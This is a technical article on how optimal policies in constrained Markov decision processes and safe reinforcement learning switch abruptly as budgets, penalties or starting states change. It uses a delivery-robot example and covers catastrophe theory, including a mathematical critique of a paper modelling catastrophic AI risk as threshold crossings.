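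Zadorojniy and Shwartz use this structure to show that if a policy is optimal, any other policy that uses no new actions is also optimal for a budget equal to its own cost. Changing the budget affects only the right-hand side of the linear program, so the multipliers that certify the old solution also certify the new one as long as unused actions stay unused. Every mixture of B and C is therefore optimal for its own accident rate. An equal mixture of A and C is not optimal, because it earns 7 with an accident probability of 0.15, and the robot could earn 7.75 at the same probability. With one budget, the designer therefore needs to adjust only one number, the probability at the fork, over a range of values of d.

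Iyer and Hemachandra (2010), in *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies*, also study how optimal randomised policies depend on the cost limit. They use the results to improve an algorithm for finding policies that eventually stop randomising. Denardo and colleagues recount that whenever the budgets can be met, an optimal agent can randomise only in a finite number of early steps and follow a fixed rule after that.

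### When the agent may not randomise

Designers often have good reasons to rule out randomness. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* adds that random decisions are hard to explain and make it hard to hold anyone accountable.

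If the robot cannot randomise, W becomes a step function. The robot takes A for budgets below 0.10, B from 0.10 to just below 0.30, and C from 0.30. Tightening the budget from 0.30 to 0.29 reduces its reward from 10 to 7, whereas a robot that can randomise would lose only 0.15. Tightening it from 0.29 to 0.10 does not change the deterministic robot's reward.

Unlike switches under a penalty, these jumps do not happen at ties. At d = 0.30, C earns 3 more than B, and the robot gives up C only because a tighter budget rules it out. Berge's theorem does not apply because the set of permitted strategies changes suddenly.

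Now add a fourth strategy, D, with a reward of 5 and an accident probability of 0.08.

| Budget d | Best single strategy | Its reward | Reward with randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | A | 4 | 6.10 |
| 0.08 | D | 5 | 6.40 |
| 0.09 | D | 5 | 6.70 |
| 0.10 | B | 7 | 7.00 |
| 0.29 | B | 7 | 9.85 |
| 0.30 | C | 10 | 10.00 |

A deterministic robot should use D for budgets from 0.08 up to 0.10, but no penalty weight λ makes D the best option. The penalised value of D is 5 − 0.08λ, which is higher than A's only if λ is below 12.5, and higher than B's only if λ is above 100.

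The plot of cost against reward shows why. Maximising reward minus λ times cost amounts to lowering a straight line of slope λ until it touches the convex hull of the points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. The line always touches the hull at a corner or along an edge. D lies beneath the edge from A to B, so the line never reaches it. A mixture of 20% A and 80% B has the same accident probability as D and earns 6.4, so a robot that can randomise does better with the mixture than with D. The sine-and-cosine problem from Ramirez and colleagues has the same shape, with a whole curve of good constrained answers that cannot be found using any penalty.

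A designer who tries every penalty weight and records the resulting policies would therefore miss D, and would not learn that a deterministic robot under a budget switches at d = 0.08. Larger problems may have many strategies that this method misses. McMahan notes that the best randomised policy is easy to compute with a linear program, while computing the best deterministic one is NP-hard even with a single limit on expected cost. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which no fast general method is known.

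Even finding a deterministic policy that satisfies two constraints is NP-hard. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves this with a classic puzzle, the search for a tour of a network that visits each of its N nodes once and returns to the start. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it leaves the starting node. An agent following a tour leaves every N steps, so it collects 1 + γᴺ + γ²ᴺ + … = 1/(1 − γᴺ). A shorter loop gives a higher total, and never returning gives a lower one. If one constraint requires the total to be at least 1/(1 − γᴺ) and the other requires it to be at most that, the only deterministic policies that satisfy both are tours. A fast method for finding such a policy would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

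Approximation is easier: for one constraint, McMahan gives an algorithm that stays within the budget and gets as close as desired to the best deterministic reward, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the precision. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends this to a fixed number of constraints if the policy may exceed each budget by a small amount. Near a step, that allowance may change which strategy is chosen. For example, with a budget of 0.299, an allowance of 0.001 is enough to let the agent choose C, which triples the accident probability.

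A deterministic learner may fail to settle on a strategy even when no setting changes. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent with two policies, always going left and always going right. It loses 1 point per step until the episode ends, and going left ends the episode sooner. Always going left fails with probability 0.89 and always going right with probability 0.59, so with a limit of 0.85 the agent should go right. But going left once and right ever after fails with probability 0.82, which is within the limit. An agent that currently goes right therefore judges a left turn to be safe and switches to always going left. It then finds that the risk is 0.89 and switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. Lee and colleagues stop the cycle by making the agent remember the constraints from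 earlier rounds, so that left remains ruled out.

### Changing something other than the budget

Randomising smooths the response to d, but not to every setting. Suppose the robot, with a budget of 0.20, gains a new route with an accident probability of exactly 0.20. If the route's reward is 8.49, tossing a coin between B and C is still better. At 8.51, the robot should take the new route every time. The overall accident rate stays at 0.20 and the best reward barely changes, so you couldn't tell from either figure that the robot had stopped using B and C. Zadorojniy and Shwartz warn that optimal policies are not, in general, continuous in a problem's parameters.

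Altman and Shwartz (1991) examine changes in the discount factor, the transition probabilities and the costs. These enter the linear program as coefficients of the unknowns, so their effects are harder to control than those of a budget. They establish conditions under which the best value is continuous in the discount factor, and analyse how optimal values and policies respond to small changes in the transition probabilities and costs. This matters for an agent that estimates transition probabilities from experience, since its estimates are always slightly wrong.

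The distribution of starting states is another setting. An ordinary MDP has a policy that is optimal from every start, but a CMDP may not, because the budget applies to an average over starts. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the next step counts. The agent starts on the left with probability β. From there, moving right earns 1 but uses 1 unit of an allowance, while staying earns nothing. Each start on the right earns 1 and adds 1 unit to the allowance. The average allowance must not be negative.

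If β is at most 0.5, the agent can always move right, and it earns 1. If β is larger, it must stay on the left with probability (2β − 1)/β, which is two thirds when β = 0.75, and its best reward is 2 − 2β, which falls gradually from 1 as β rises. If the agent cannot randomise, it must always stay on the left once β exceeds 0.5, so its reward drops immediately from 1 to about 0.5.

Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove that with randomisation the best value is always concave in the starting distribution. Testing a policy only on cases where every episode starts in the same state can therefore miss its worst shortfall. In the two-state example, always staying on the left is optimal if every episode starts on the left. It is also optimal if every episode starts on the right, because there is nothing to decide there. With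 an even mixture of starts, however, it earns 0.5 when 1 is possible.

They also derive three upper bounds on the best value after a change, using solutions that a designer already has. The bound based on multipliers was the tightest in their experiments and needs only one solved problem. Applied to a change of budget from d₀ to d, it says

W(d) ≤ W(d₀) + λ₀(d − d₀),

where λ₀ is the multiplier at d₀. From d₀ = 0.20, where λ₀ = 15, the bound for the robot at d = 0.30 is 10, which is exact. At d = 0.05 it gives 6.25, although the true value is 5.5, because the multiplier doubles along the way. The bound never understates what is achievable, but it gives no warning that a different pair of strategies has come into play.

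### When the budget is almost too tight to meet

Below some value of d, no policy meets the budget. For the robot, that value is 0, because it can always take A, which has no accident risk. If a storm gave A an accident probability of 0.02 and left the other routes no safer, a budget of 0.02 would still allow a reward of 4, but no policy would meet a budget of 0.019. This is a true discontinuity that randomising cannot remove. Constrained optimisation theory does not specify what the agent should do then, so the designer must provide a fallback, such as refusing to make the trip.

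Slater's condition requires some policy whose cost is strictly below the budget, which rules out a budget equal to the lowest achievable cost. When the condition holds in a discounted CMDP with finitely many states and actions, small changes in rewards, costs or transition probabilities change the set of permitted randomised policies only slightly. Berge's theorem then implies that the best achievable value is continuous in these quantities.

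On the edge, the best value can jump even though d stays fixed. Suppose the budget is 0 and the robot can also take a footbridge that earns 6 and has no accidents. If the bridge's accident probability rises to one in a million, the robot can no longer cross it, and its best reward falls from 6 to 4. A budget of 0.01 removes the jump. Even if the accident probability reached 0.02, the robot could still cross on half its trips and earn 5 on average.

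*Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems* (Altman and Gaitsgory, 1993) studies "singular" CMDPs, in which both the best value and the best policy are discontinuous, and gives conditions that ensure stability. *Singularly perturbed linear programs* (2016) shows that, for linear programs in general, the best value can jump under an arbitrarily small perturbation even when Slater's condition holds, if a further regularity assumption about the program's equations fails.

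At the smallest feasible budget, the multiplier may also not be unique, or may be infinite. For the robot at d = 0, every λ from 30 upwards is a valid multiplier, so the value an algorithm reports there is not very informative. With finitely many states and actions, at least one finite multiplier always exists. Beutler and Ross allow a continuous range of actions, and they point out that the multiplier can then be infinite, in which case the penalty method fails. For example, suppose an agent in a one-step problem chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, earns x and incurs a cost of x². With a budget of d, its best reward is √d and the multiplier is 1/(2√d), which is 5 at d = 0.01 and 50 at d = 0.0001. At d = 0 the only permitted speed is 0, but no finite penalty weight λ makes that speed optimal, because the best speed is 1/(2λ) when λ is at least 0.5 and 1 when λ is smaller.

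An agent that learns about its environment can wrongly conclude that no policy meets its risk budget. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, note that this could happen for arbitrarily long periods with an earlier method, which treated the current estimates of the transition probabilities as exact. Their algorithm considers all the transition probabilities consistent with the data and looks for a combination of probabilities and policy that satisfies the constraints.

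## Which kinds of switch are typical, and which need fine tuning?

A designer who varies one setting will usually see ties between two strategies, like the delivery robot's switches under a penalty. A tie among three strategies is rarer, because two settings must have the right values at the same time. The mathematical ideas of genericity and codimension make "usually" precise.

### Counting conditions

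A feature of a problem is generic if it survives every sufficiently small change to the problem. The tie between the robot's routes past the edge (B) and straight across (C) is generic when the penalty weight λ varies. If C's reward were 10.1 instead of 10, the tie would still exist, but at λ = 15.5 instead of λ = 15.

Codimension is the number of independent equations that the settings must satisfy for a feature to occur. Routes B and C tie when 7 − 0.1λ = 10 − 0.3λ. This is one equation, so the tie has codimension 1, and adjusting one setting, such as λ, is enough to produce it. A tie among all three routes must satisfy two equations. A single value of λ would satisfy both only by coincidence, and after a small change in any one route's reward, no value would.

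Bogaevsky (2002), in *Perestroikas of Shocks and Singularities of Minimum Functions*, lists the generic ways in which the minimum of a smooth function can be shared by more than one point or be degenerate when up to four settings vary. The paper is about shocks, the moving surfaces where velocity jumps in a simplified model of flowing matter, but the list applies to any smooth function with parameters. Turning the function upside down gives the same list for maxima.

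The list uses labels for the shapes of peaks. A1 is an ordinary rounded peak, like that of −x², and A3 is a flatter one, like that of −x⁴. A superscript counts the peaks that tie for highest, so A1² means two ordinary peaks of equal height and A1³ means three. (The A has nothing to do with route A.)

| Settings varied | Events that become possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | Two peaks tie (A1²) |
| 2 | Three peaks tie (A1³), or two tied peaks merge (A3) |
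| 3 | Four peaks tie (A1⁴), or two merging peaks tie with a third (A1A3) |
| 4 | Five peaks tie (A1⁵), two merging peaks tie with two others (A1²A3), or three peaks merge (A5) |

The codimension of an entry is the sum of 1 for each A1, 3 for an A3 and 5 for an A5, minus 1. An A3 adds more than an A1 because its second and third derivatives must be zero as well as its first. If only the first two derivatives were zero, the function would look like x³ near that point and have no peak there.

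Two settings can serve as the coordinates of a map. Strategies tie for best along curves that separate regions with different best strategies. Together, these curves make up the Maxwell set. On a typical map, they can meet at triple points (A1³) or stop at end points (A3).

The list of typical switches doesn't get longer when more quantities are needed to describe a policy. Bogaevsky shows that, with up to six settings, a typical best peak is flat in at most one direction. Flatness in two directions would need three second derivatives and four third derivatives to be zero, which is seven conditions.

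The classification's assumptions fail for the raw weights of neural networks. In many networks, doubling a unit's input weights and bias and halving its output weights leaves the policy unchanged, so the optima are flat in many directions. The classification is better suited to the policies that networks represent.

What is typical also depends on which changes to the problem are possible. For example, exact ties between correct answers last as long as the scoring rule gives every correct answer the same reward.

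### When three strategies tie

Suppose, as before, that wind multiplies only route B's accident probability by w. The penalised values are 4 for A, 7 − 0.1wλ for B and 10 − 0.3λ for C. Routes B and C tie at λ = 30/(3 − w), and A and B tie at λ = 30/w.

| Wind factor w | Robot leaves C at λ = | Robot adopts A at λ = |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| 1.2 | 16.7 | 25.0 |
| 1.4 | 18.8 | 21.4 |
| 1.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
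| 1.6 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The range of weights for which route B is best shrinks as the wind strengthens. It closes at w = 1.5 and λ = 20, where all three routes are worth 4. In stronger wind, the robot switches directly from route C to route A as λ rises, so its accident probability falls from 0.30 to 0 in one step instead of two.

This triple point is generic when both w and λ vary. Changing A's reward to 4.1, for example, would only move the point to about w = 1.47 and λ = 19.7. A four-way tie would need fine tuning, because a fourth route with an accident probability of 0.08 would share the triple point only if its reward were exactly 5.6.

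Bogaevsky also describes how the number of switching points along one setting can change as a second setting varies. Two can merge into one, as they do here, or one can split into two. A single switching point can appear or disappear at an end point, and a pair can appear or disappear together where a curve of ties turns back. Environment parameters can produce such pairs, but λ cannot if each strategy's reward and cost are fixed.

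### Where a curve of ties ends

Suppose the robot must pass a pothole. Let x be its distance to the right of the pothole's centre, with negative values on the left, and let its penalised value be

J(x) = −x⁴/4 + ax²/2 + bx.

Here a measures how much the robot gains by avoiding the centre, and b is the advantage of the right side over the left.

When b = 0, the slope of J is x(a − x²). If a is positive, the slope is zero at x = 0 and at x = ±√a. The second derivative, a − 3x², equals a at the centre and −2a at the other two points, so the centre is a valley and the others are peaks. Both peaks have height a²/4, so passing on the left ties with passing on the right.

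For any b, J(x) − J(−x) = 2bx. When b is positive, every position on the right is better than its mirror image on the left, so the best position is on the right, and the reverse holds when b is negative. As b rises through 0, the best position jumps from −√a to √a, a distance of 2√a. The best value of J is continuous but has a kink at b = 0.

If a is zero or negative, the second derivative is negative everywhere except possibly at x = 0. J then has a single peak, which moves continuously as b changes. At a = 0 the peak is at the cube root of b, so it moves very quickly near b = 0 but never jumps.

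| a | Jump at b = 0 | Total movement from b = −0.001 to b = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.001 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.265 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.002 |

Someone who tested only b = −0.001 and b = 0.001 would find it hard to tell the jump at a = 0.01 from the continuous change at a = 0.

The ties lie along the line b = 0 for positive a and end at a = 0. The two competing peaks merge at this end point, which is the cusp of singularity theory. Bogaevsky proves that, near any generic end point, a smooth change of coordinates turns the function into this form, apart from an added term that does not affect which choice is best.

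A second setting can therefore remove a switch. If someone partly fills the pothole, so that *a* falls below zero, the robot's path shifts gradually as *b* changes.

A change in settings can also go around the end point. At a = 1 and b = −0.1, the robot passes about 1.05 to the left. Lowering a to −1, raising b to 0.1, and then raising a back to 1 moves the best position continuously to about 1.05 on the right. Raising b directly with a fixed at 1 would make the best position jump by 2. An agent that learns by small adjustments could follow the indirect path, but on the direct path it might stay on the left after the tie.

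On a map of safety settings, a curve of ties, where two strategies are equally good, can stop partway across only if one strategy can change gradually into the other. A robot with three fixed routes has no intermediate routes, so its curves can stop only where they meet other ties or reach the edge of the map.

Symmetry can make an untypical event look typical. If the track is symmetrical, b is exactly 0, and raising a alone takes the robot through the end point, an event of codimension 2. With even a slight advantage on the right, say b = 0.01, the best position would drift to the right as a increased, without a switch.

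### Five types of critical point

Limits on the agent's choices make other events possible. In 1986 Jongen, Jonker and Twilt classified these events for smooth problems with one setting, which is θ here. *Generic Property of the Partial Calmness Condition for Bilevel Programming Problems*, by Ke, Yao and colleagues, sets out the classification and applies it to contracts. For example, an employer chooses a bonus, and a worker then chooses their preferred level of effort. A designer who sets a penalty weight for an agent is in a similar position to the employer.

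A constraint is active if the agent's choice lies exactly on its limit. A generalised critical point is a permitted choice where some weighted sum of the gradients of the objective and the active constraints is zero, with at least one weight not zero. Every local optimum is such a point, though some of these points are not optima. The classification depends on three conditions:

- **Independence:** no active constraint's gradient is a weighted sum of the others.
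- **Strict complementarity:** every active constraint has a multiplier other than zero, so it is actually pressing on the solution.
- **Curvature:** the objective, adjusted for the constraints' multipliers, is not flat in any direction that the active constraints leave free.

The examples in this table have a single choice, x.

| Type | What fails | Example | What happens to the local optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
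| 1 | Nothing | Maximise −(x − θ)² | It continues smoothly |
| 2 | Strict complementarity, for one constraint | Maximise −(x − θ)² with x ≤ 1 | It continues, with a kink at θ = 1 |
| 3 | Curvature, in one direction | Maximise x³ − θx near x = 0 | It meets a valley at θ = 0 and vanishes, and the curve of critical points turns back |
| 4 | Independence, with no more active constraints than dimensions | Maximise x with x² ≤ θ | It vanishes with the last permitted choice as θ falls to 0, and the curve turns back |
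| 5 | Independence, with one more active constraint than dimensions | Maximise x with x ≤ θ and x ≤ 1, or with 0 ≤ x ≤ θ | It continues with a kink at θ = 1 in the first case and vanishes at θ = 0 in the second |

A local optimum can also vanish at a point of type 2. Suppose an agent maximises (x − θ)² for x between 0 and 5. While θ is slightly above zero, x = 0 is a local optimum because small steps away from it lower the reward. When θ falls to zero, those steps raise the reward, and an agent at x = 0 will move to x = 5.

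At a point of type 4, no finite multipliers balance the objective against the constraints, so no penalty weight can replace the limit. The agent that chose its speed under a budget of zero had the same problem. *Normal Forms in One-Parametric Optimization* (Davydov and Jongen, 2001) derives standard formulas for the problem near each of the five types.

Ke and colleagues also restate a theorem of Jongen and Shikhman about global optima. In a generic problem with one setting, each value of the setting has either a single global optimum, of type 1, 2, 4 or 5, or exactly two, both of type 1. If there are two, the difference between their objective values changes at a nonzero rate as the setting moves, so one overtakes the other.

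Type 3, the fold, is missing because a fold point is not a peak, so some other choice must already be better. An optimal agent therefore never encounters a fold, but an agent that has stayed on a lower peak can.

In these problems, the typical jumps in a global optimum happen when two optima tie or when the permitted choices around the optimum disappear. The second case is similar to that of a robot that cannot randomise, which loses route C when its budget falls below 0.30.

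### The shape of the permitted region

As the risk budget d rises, the permitted region usually just grows. But a new, separate piece appears when d passes the cost at a local minimum, and two pieces can join when d passes the cost at a saddle point.

Hamada, Hayano and Teramoto (2024), in *Characterization of generic parameter families of constraint mappings in optimization*, classify the forms that constraints themselves can take near a permitted point when up to four parameters vary. They simplify a problem by dropping inactive constraints and using equations to eliminate variables. They then group constraints that match after certain smooth changes, all of which preserve the permitted region up to a change of coordinates. Their main theorem shows that any family with up to four parameters can be perturbed by an arbitrarily small amount so that only the forms on their list occur.

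The list leaves out the objective, so it can show how the permitted region changes but not which choice is best. Hamada and colleagues expect that including objectives may be much harder.

They use the theory to check two standard test problems for optimisation algorithms. In the first, C1-DTLZ1, two active constraints have parallel gradients at a continuum of points. This arrangement has infinite codimension, so they conclude that one cannot expect to see it in real problems. The second, C2-DTLZ2, has points of codimension 1 at special values of a parameter r, including about 0.58 and 0.82 when there are three objectives. Anyone who varied r would pass through these values, so this behaviour is generic.

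Tests of safe agents may have the same weakness as C1-DTLZ1. A grid world with a symmetrical layout and round-number rewards can contain exact ties and parallel constraints that a real task would not have. Repeating a test with slightly different rewards and positions would show whether a switch depends on those ties or parallel constraints.

### Why finite CMDPs need separate treatment

A CMDP with finitely many states and actions is a linear program, and linear programs differ from typical smooth problems in how they meet the curvature condition. Every second derivative of a linear function is zero, so the condition can hold only at a corner, where the active constraints leave no direction free. When B and C tie at λ = 15, every mixture of them is also optimal, so the optima form an edge instead of two separate peaks.

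A small amount of curvature in the objective would change this result. Let p be the probability that the robot takes C instead of B, and let s = 3 − 0.2λ be C's advantage in penalised value. Apart from a constant, the robot maximises sp. With a curved term added, it maximises sp + kp²/2.

| Curvature k | Best p as s rises |
|---|---|
| Negative | Rises gradually from 0 at s = 0 to 1 at s = −k |
| Zero | Jumps from 0 to 1 at s = 0, where every p ties |
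| Positive | Jumps from 0 to 1 at s = −k/2, where only the two ends tie |

The linear problem lies on the border between gradual change and a jump between two local optima, so the sign of k determines which one occurs, however small k is. With positive k, both ends are local optima when s is between −k and 0, and a learner that makes small adjustments could get stuck at the worse one. A bonus for randomness favours gradual change because it curves the objective downwards.

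If the rewards, costs or transition probabilities are slightly wrong, the problem is still a linear program. The useful definition of "generic" for a CMDP therefore allows changes only to those quantities and to the budget. Li and colleagues used this kind of definition in their result about neighbouring policies on the Pareto front.

The budget form of the robot's problem fits the five types well. The two free quantities are the probabilities of B and C, and the remaining probability goes to A. When d is between 0.10 and 0.30, the budget and the rule that A's probability cannot be negative are both active constraints, so the solution is a corner of type 1.

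At d = 0.10 the robot always takes B, and three constraints are active in two dimensions, which makes this a point of type 5. Ke and colleagues show that the possible multipliers at such a point form a line segment if the solution continues beyond it, or a ray if the permitted region is about to vanish. The solution continues beyond d = 0.10, and the budget's multiplier there can be anything from 15 to 30. The permitted region is about to vanish at d = 0, where every multiplier from 30 upwards is valid.

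The penalty form does not fit. At λ = 15, the constraint that keeps C's probability from falling below zero has a multiplier of zero at B, as at a point of type 2. But type 2 also requires curvature once that constraint is dropped, and the robot's objective is flat from B to C.

### The dispute over catastrophe theory

Hassler Whitney described the fold and the cusp in 1955. René Thom turned the study of them into a general account of sudden change, which Christopher Zeeman named catastrophe theory. Thom listed seven "elementary catastrophes", which cover the typical degenerate points when up to four control variables change. Zeeman applied the theory to stock market crashes in 1974, and others used it in many fields. *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003) traces this history.

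Thom's list of seven catastrophes includes the fold, which is not on Bogaevsky's list. It excludes a tie between two ordinary peaks because neither peak is degenerate, although a tie is the typical event for an optimal agent. Rosser notes that anyone who uses the fold or the cusp must also assume how the system moves between its possible resting states. An optimal agent moves at the tie, but a learner may move later and may move back at different settings.

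Critics soon objected that enthusiasts were applying catastrophe theory where it explained little. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, Sussmann and Zahler (1978) used Isnard and Zeeman's model of war as their main example. They argued that the catastrophes in many social science models merely restate that discontinuities exist. In an earlier critique, *Catastrophe Theory*, Sussmann explicitly adopted a Popperian standard, which requires a theory to make predictions that observation could refute.

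The dispute was heated. Poston (1978), in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, cites letters to *Nature* that pointed out errors and misquotations in another article by the same two critics. *Catastrophe theory and its critics* defends the theory mainly on philosophical grounds and accepts that its practical results are limited. Rosser agrees that the theory was exaggerated and misused, but argues that economists went too far in rejecting it altogether. The theory's reputation never fell as far among mathematicians as it did among economists.

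As mathematics, the theory classifies the possible forms of a sudden change and was never meant to locate one. This is one reply to the critics, but it concedes much of their objection. A designer who knows that two settings can produce a cusp still doesn't know whether a particular agent has one or where it is. Similarly, Bogaevsky calls the practical worth of his own main theorem "problematic" because a user can't tell from it whether a given case is generic. He then supplies tests for identifying the singularity from a known function.

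When the objective is known, we can use the classification to make testable predictions. In the pothole example, the jump is 2√a, so its square shrinks in proportion to a. A designer could measure the jump at several values of a second setting, plot its square against that setting, and extend the line to estimate where the switch disappears. If the points did not approach a straight line near the supposed end point, the cusp model would be wrong. Many models of penalised agents have a known objective, whereas Isnard and Zeeman had no agreed function for a nation to maximise when it goes to war.

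### A test case from AI risk

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies the fold and the cusp to AI. In this model, a number x describes an AI system's state, such as its degree of misalignment, and a control parameter α varies at random. The system stays in a safe state near x = 0 while α is below a threshold α_c, but when α rises above α_c, x jumps to a large value and causes a loss Y. The main theorem relates the chance of an extreme loss to the chance of crossing the threshold. Its conclusion is that the losses have a heavy tail, which makes extreme losses much more likely than under a normal distribution.

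The objection from the 1970s applies fully here. Perrier leaves the meaning of α open, suggesting computing power, data, "agenticness" and the strength of adversarial attacks, among other possibilities. Perrier also leaves matching the forms to real systems for future work. The paper assumes the jump and gives no way to find α_c or to tell whether a real system has such a threshold.

The paper's working example also conflicts with its assumptions. The system is supposed to settle at a local minimum of x³ − αx, where the slope 3x² − α is zero. When α is negative, the slope is never zero, so there is no safe state below the threshold of α = 0. When α is positive, the minimum is at x = √(α/3), which is close to zero just above the threshold (x = 0.1 at α = 0.03). Reversing the sign of α would put the safe state below the threshold, but then x would fall without limit above it, and the formula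 would not determine where the system ends up or how large the loss is.

The theorem has a separate problem. It assumes that for large y

Pr(Y > y) = Pr(α ≥ α_c + η(y)),

where η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. The right-hand side then approaches the probability of crossing the threshold, which is positive. But the probability that a finite loss exceeds y must approach zero. The two sides can agree only if the loss has a positive chance of being infinite.

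Later in the proof, the loss grows as a power of α − α_c, so η(y) grows with y instead of shrinking. An extreme loss then requires α far above the threshold, where a formula meant for values near the threshold may no longer hold. The tail of the losses also depends on the distribution of α. If α has an upper limit, so does the loss.

A threshold could produce a heavy tail if losses grew without bound as α approached it from above. If the loss were 1/(α − α_c), for example, it would exceed y only when α was above the threshold by less than 1/y. If the probability density of α near the threshold were about f, the probability of this would be about f/y, which falls slowly enough as y grows to be a heavy tail. Neither the fold nor the cusp provides such a loss. In the cusp, the distance to a new resting state stays finite, and the fold does not specify a new resting state.

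## Why can nearly identical starting points call for opposite actions?

The best action can also change abruptly with the agent's state, such as its position, even when every setting stays fixed. A driver slightly left of centre should pass a broken-down lorry on the left, but one slightly right of centre should pass it on the right. At a point between them, the two options tie, as the delivery robot's routes did. If a setting changes, this point moves, and an agent near it may need to reverse its action.

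### An obstacle in the middle of the road

Suppose a robot rolls forward at 1 metre per second towards an obstacle that is 5 metres ahead and 2 metres wide. Let y be the robot's distance in metres to the right of the obstacle's centre line, and suppose it should move sideways as little as possible. It must move 1 − y metres right to clear the right edge or 1 + y metres left to clear the left edge, so it should go right when y is positive and left when y is negative.

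If rough ground makes going left as bad as travelling an extra h metres, the tie moves to y = −h/2. Raising h from 0 to 0.02 moves the tie by only 1 cm, but a robot that starts 0.5 cm left of centre should now go right instead of left. When h reaches 2, the tie reaches the obstacle's left edge. Above that value, every robot whose path is blocked should go right, wherever it starts.

A policy whose action changes abruptly at the tie (y = 0) solves the original problem (h = 0). The robot clears the obstacle from every start if it moves away from the centre line at 0.2 metres per second and goes right when y is exactly 0. The usual neural-network policies for continuous control cannot change abruptly like this, because their output varies continuously with their input. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) show in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this continuity alone can make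 a policy unsafe, however well it is trained.

Suppose the robot moves sideways at a speed of ky until it is clear of the obstacle. In 5 seconds y grows by a factor of e⁵ᵏ, so the robot hits the obstacle if it starts within e⁻⁵ᵏ metres of the centre line. This distance is about 7 mm with k = 1 and about 0.05 mm with k = 2, and it stays above zero however steep the policy is.

Under any continuous rule, the robot's sideways position when it reaches the obstacle depends continuously on where it started. If the rule sends the robot past the left edge from one starting point and past the right edge from another, it sends the robot to the middle of the obstacle from some starting point between them.

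### Loops that cannot shrink

Zou and colleagues generalise this argument using topology, the study of properties that don't change under continuous deformation. A region is simply connected if it is in one piece and every closed loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. A floor with a pillar is not simply connected, because a loop around the pillar gets caught, but a room with a ball floating in it is, because a loop around the ball can slip over the top.

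A set is called contractible here if every loop in it can shrink to a point within the safe region. (The usual definition in topology is stricter.) This definition is applied to the "reachable tuple", which contains every pair of a state and a time that the system passes through from any permitted start, up to a deadline T.

Both theorems assume that the policy and the system's dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

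- **Suboptimality:** if the best solution has a reachable tuple that is not contractible, no continuous policy can achieve that solution.
- **Infeasibility:** if the set of starting states is not contractible but the set of goal states is, no continuous policy can bring every start safely to the goal by the deadline.

To see why the second theorem holds, suppose one robot starts at each point of a ring around a pillar. A continuous policy keeps neighbouring robots close together, so the robots always form a closed loop. If every robot is in the goal region at the deadline, the loop can then shrink to a point within that region. If no robot had touched the pillar on the way, the motion followed by the shrinking would have shrunk the original ring to a point without crossing the pillar, which is impossible. At least one robot must therefore hit the pillar or miss the goal.

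The first theorem applies to a row of starting points in front of an obstacle. If the leftmost robot passes the obstacle on the left and the rightmost passes it on the right, their paths, the row of starting points and a line through the goal region form a loop around the obstacle. A safe continuous policy cannot produce such a loop.

The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim than its theorems, that a feasible policy must be discontinuous wherever the safe region is not simply connected. But a robot that always moved right at 0.4 metres per second would clear the obstacle from every start in front of it, and its policy would be continuous. A robot near the left edge would travel almost 2 metres sideways when a few centimetres would have been enough. Zou and colleagues illustrate a safe one-sided policy like this. A continuous policy makes a collision unavoidable only if the starts surround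 the obstacle or the policy passes it on both sides.

The deadline matters too, because without one a robot could stay safe by stopping in front of the obstacle and never arriving. The theorems consider only loops of starting points, so they do not apply to the floating ball, although the same argument works for a sphere of starting points around the ball.

### Simulated vehicles and a mobile robot

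Zou and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated driving tasks. In the first, a car must steer around a stationary obstacle and return to its path. In the second, another vehicle approaches from the left at constant speed, and the car must either accelerate and pass first or slow down and yield.

The paper compares its own algorithm, MUPO, with SAC and DSAC, two standard algorithms with continuous policies. The MUPO network proposes two actions, gives each a probability, and takes the more probable one, so the chosen action jumps where the two probabilities cross. MUPO handles the safety constraint by subtracting a large fixed penalty from the reward whenever the car breaks it.

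In ordinary evaluation with random starts, MUPO and DSAC earned similar rewards and both appeared safe. They differed when the car started the first task at +0.01, 0 and −0.01 metres from the centre line. MUPO's steering changed sharply between these starts, and the car avoided the obstacle. DSAC's steering changed smoothly from left to right, so near the centre the car went almost straight ahead and broke the safety constraint. In the second task, the continuous policies likewise blended accelerating with braking, whereas MUPO switched from one to the other.

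They then drove a Geekplus M200, a warehouse-type robot, at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. With a continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but hit it when it started in the centre. With the MUPO policy, it avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried. They present individual trajectories but no collision rates, so the experiment shows that the failure occurs on a real machine but not how often.

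Random testing is likely to miss it. In the robot example with k = 1, a start chosen at random across the obstacle's width has a 0.7% chance of landing in the dangerous strip, and 100 random starts have about an even chance of all missing it. With k = 2, even 1,000 random starts would miss it about 96% of the time. Zou and colleagues suggest that earlier research overlooked the problem for this reason. (Knowing where the tie lies makes a much more efficient test possible.)

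### A lake with two futures

In the obstacle problem, symmetry makes the tie easy to find. *Shallow lake economics run deep* (Wagener, 2013) reviews a harder case that economists have studied, the management of a polluted lake.

Rain washes phosphorus from fertiliser into a shallow lake. At first this helps large water plants to grow, but more phosphorus feeds algae, which cloud the water until the plants die. The plants had sheltered the tiny animals that eat algae and had held the sediment in place, so the water becomes cloudier still. A simple model of this is

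ds/dt = a − bs + s²/(1 + s²),

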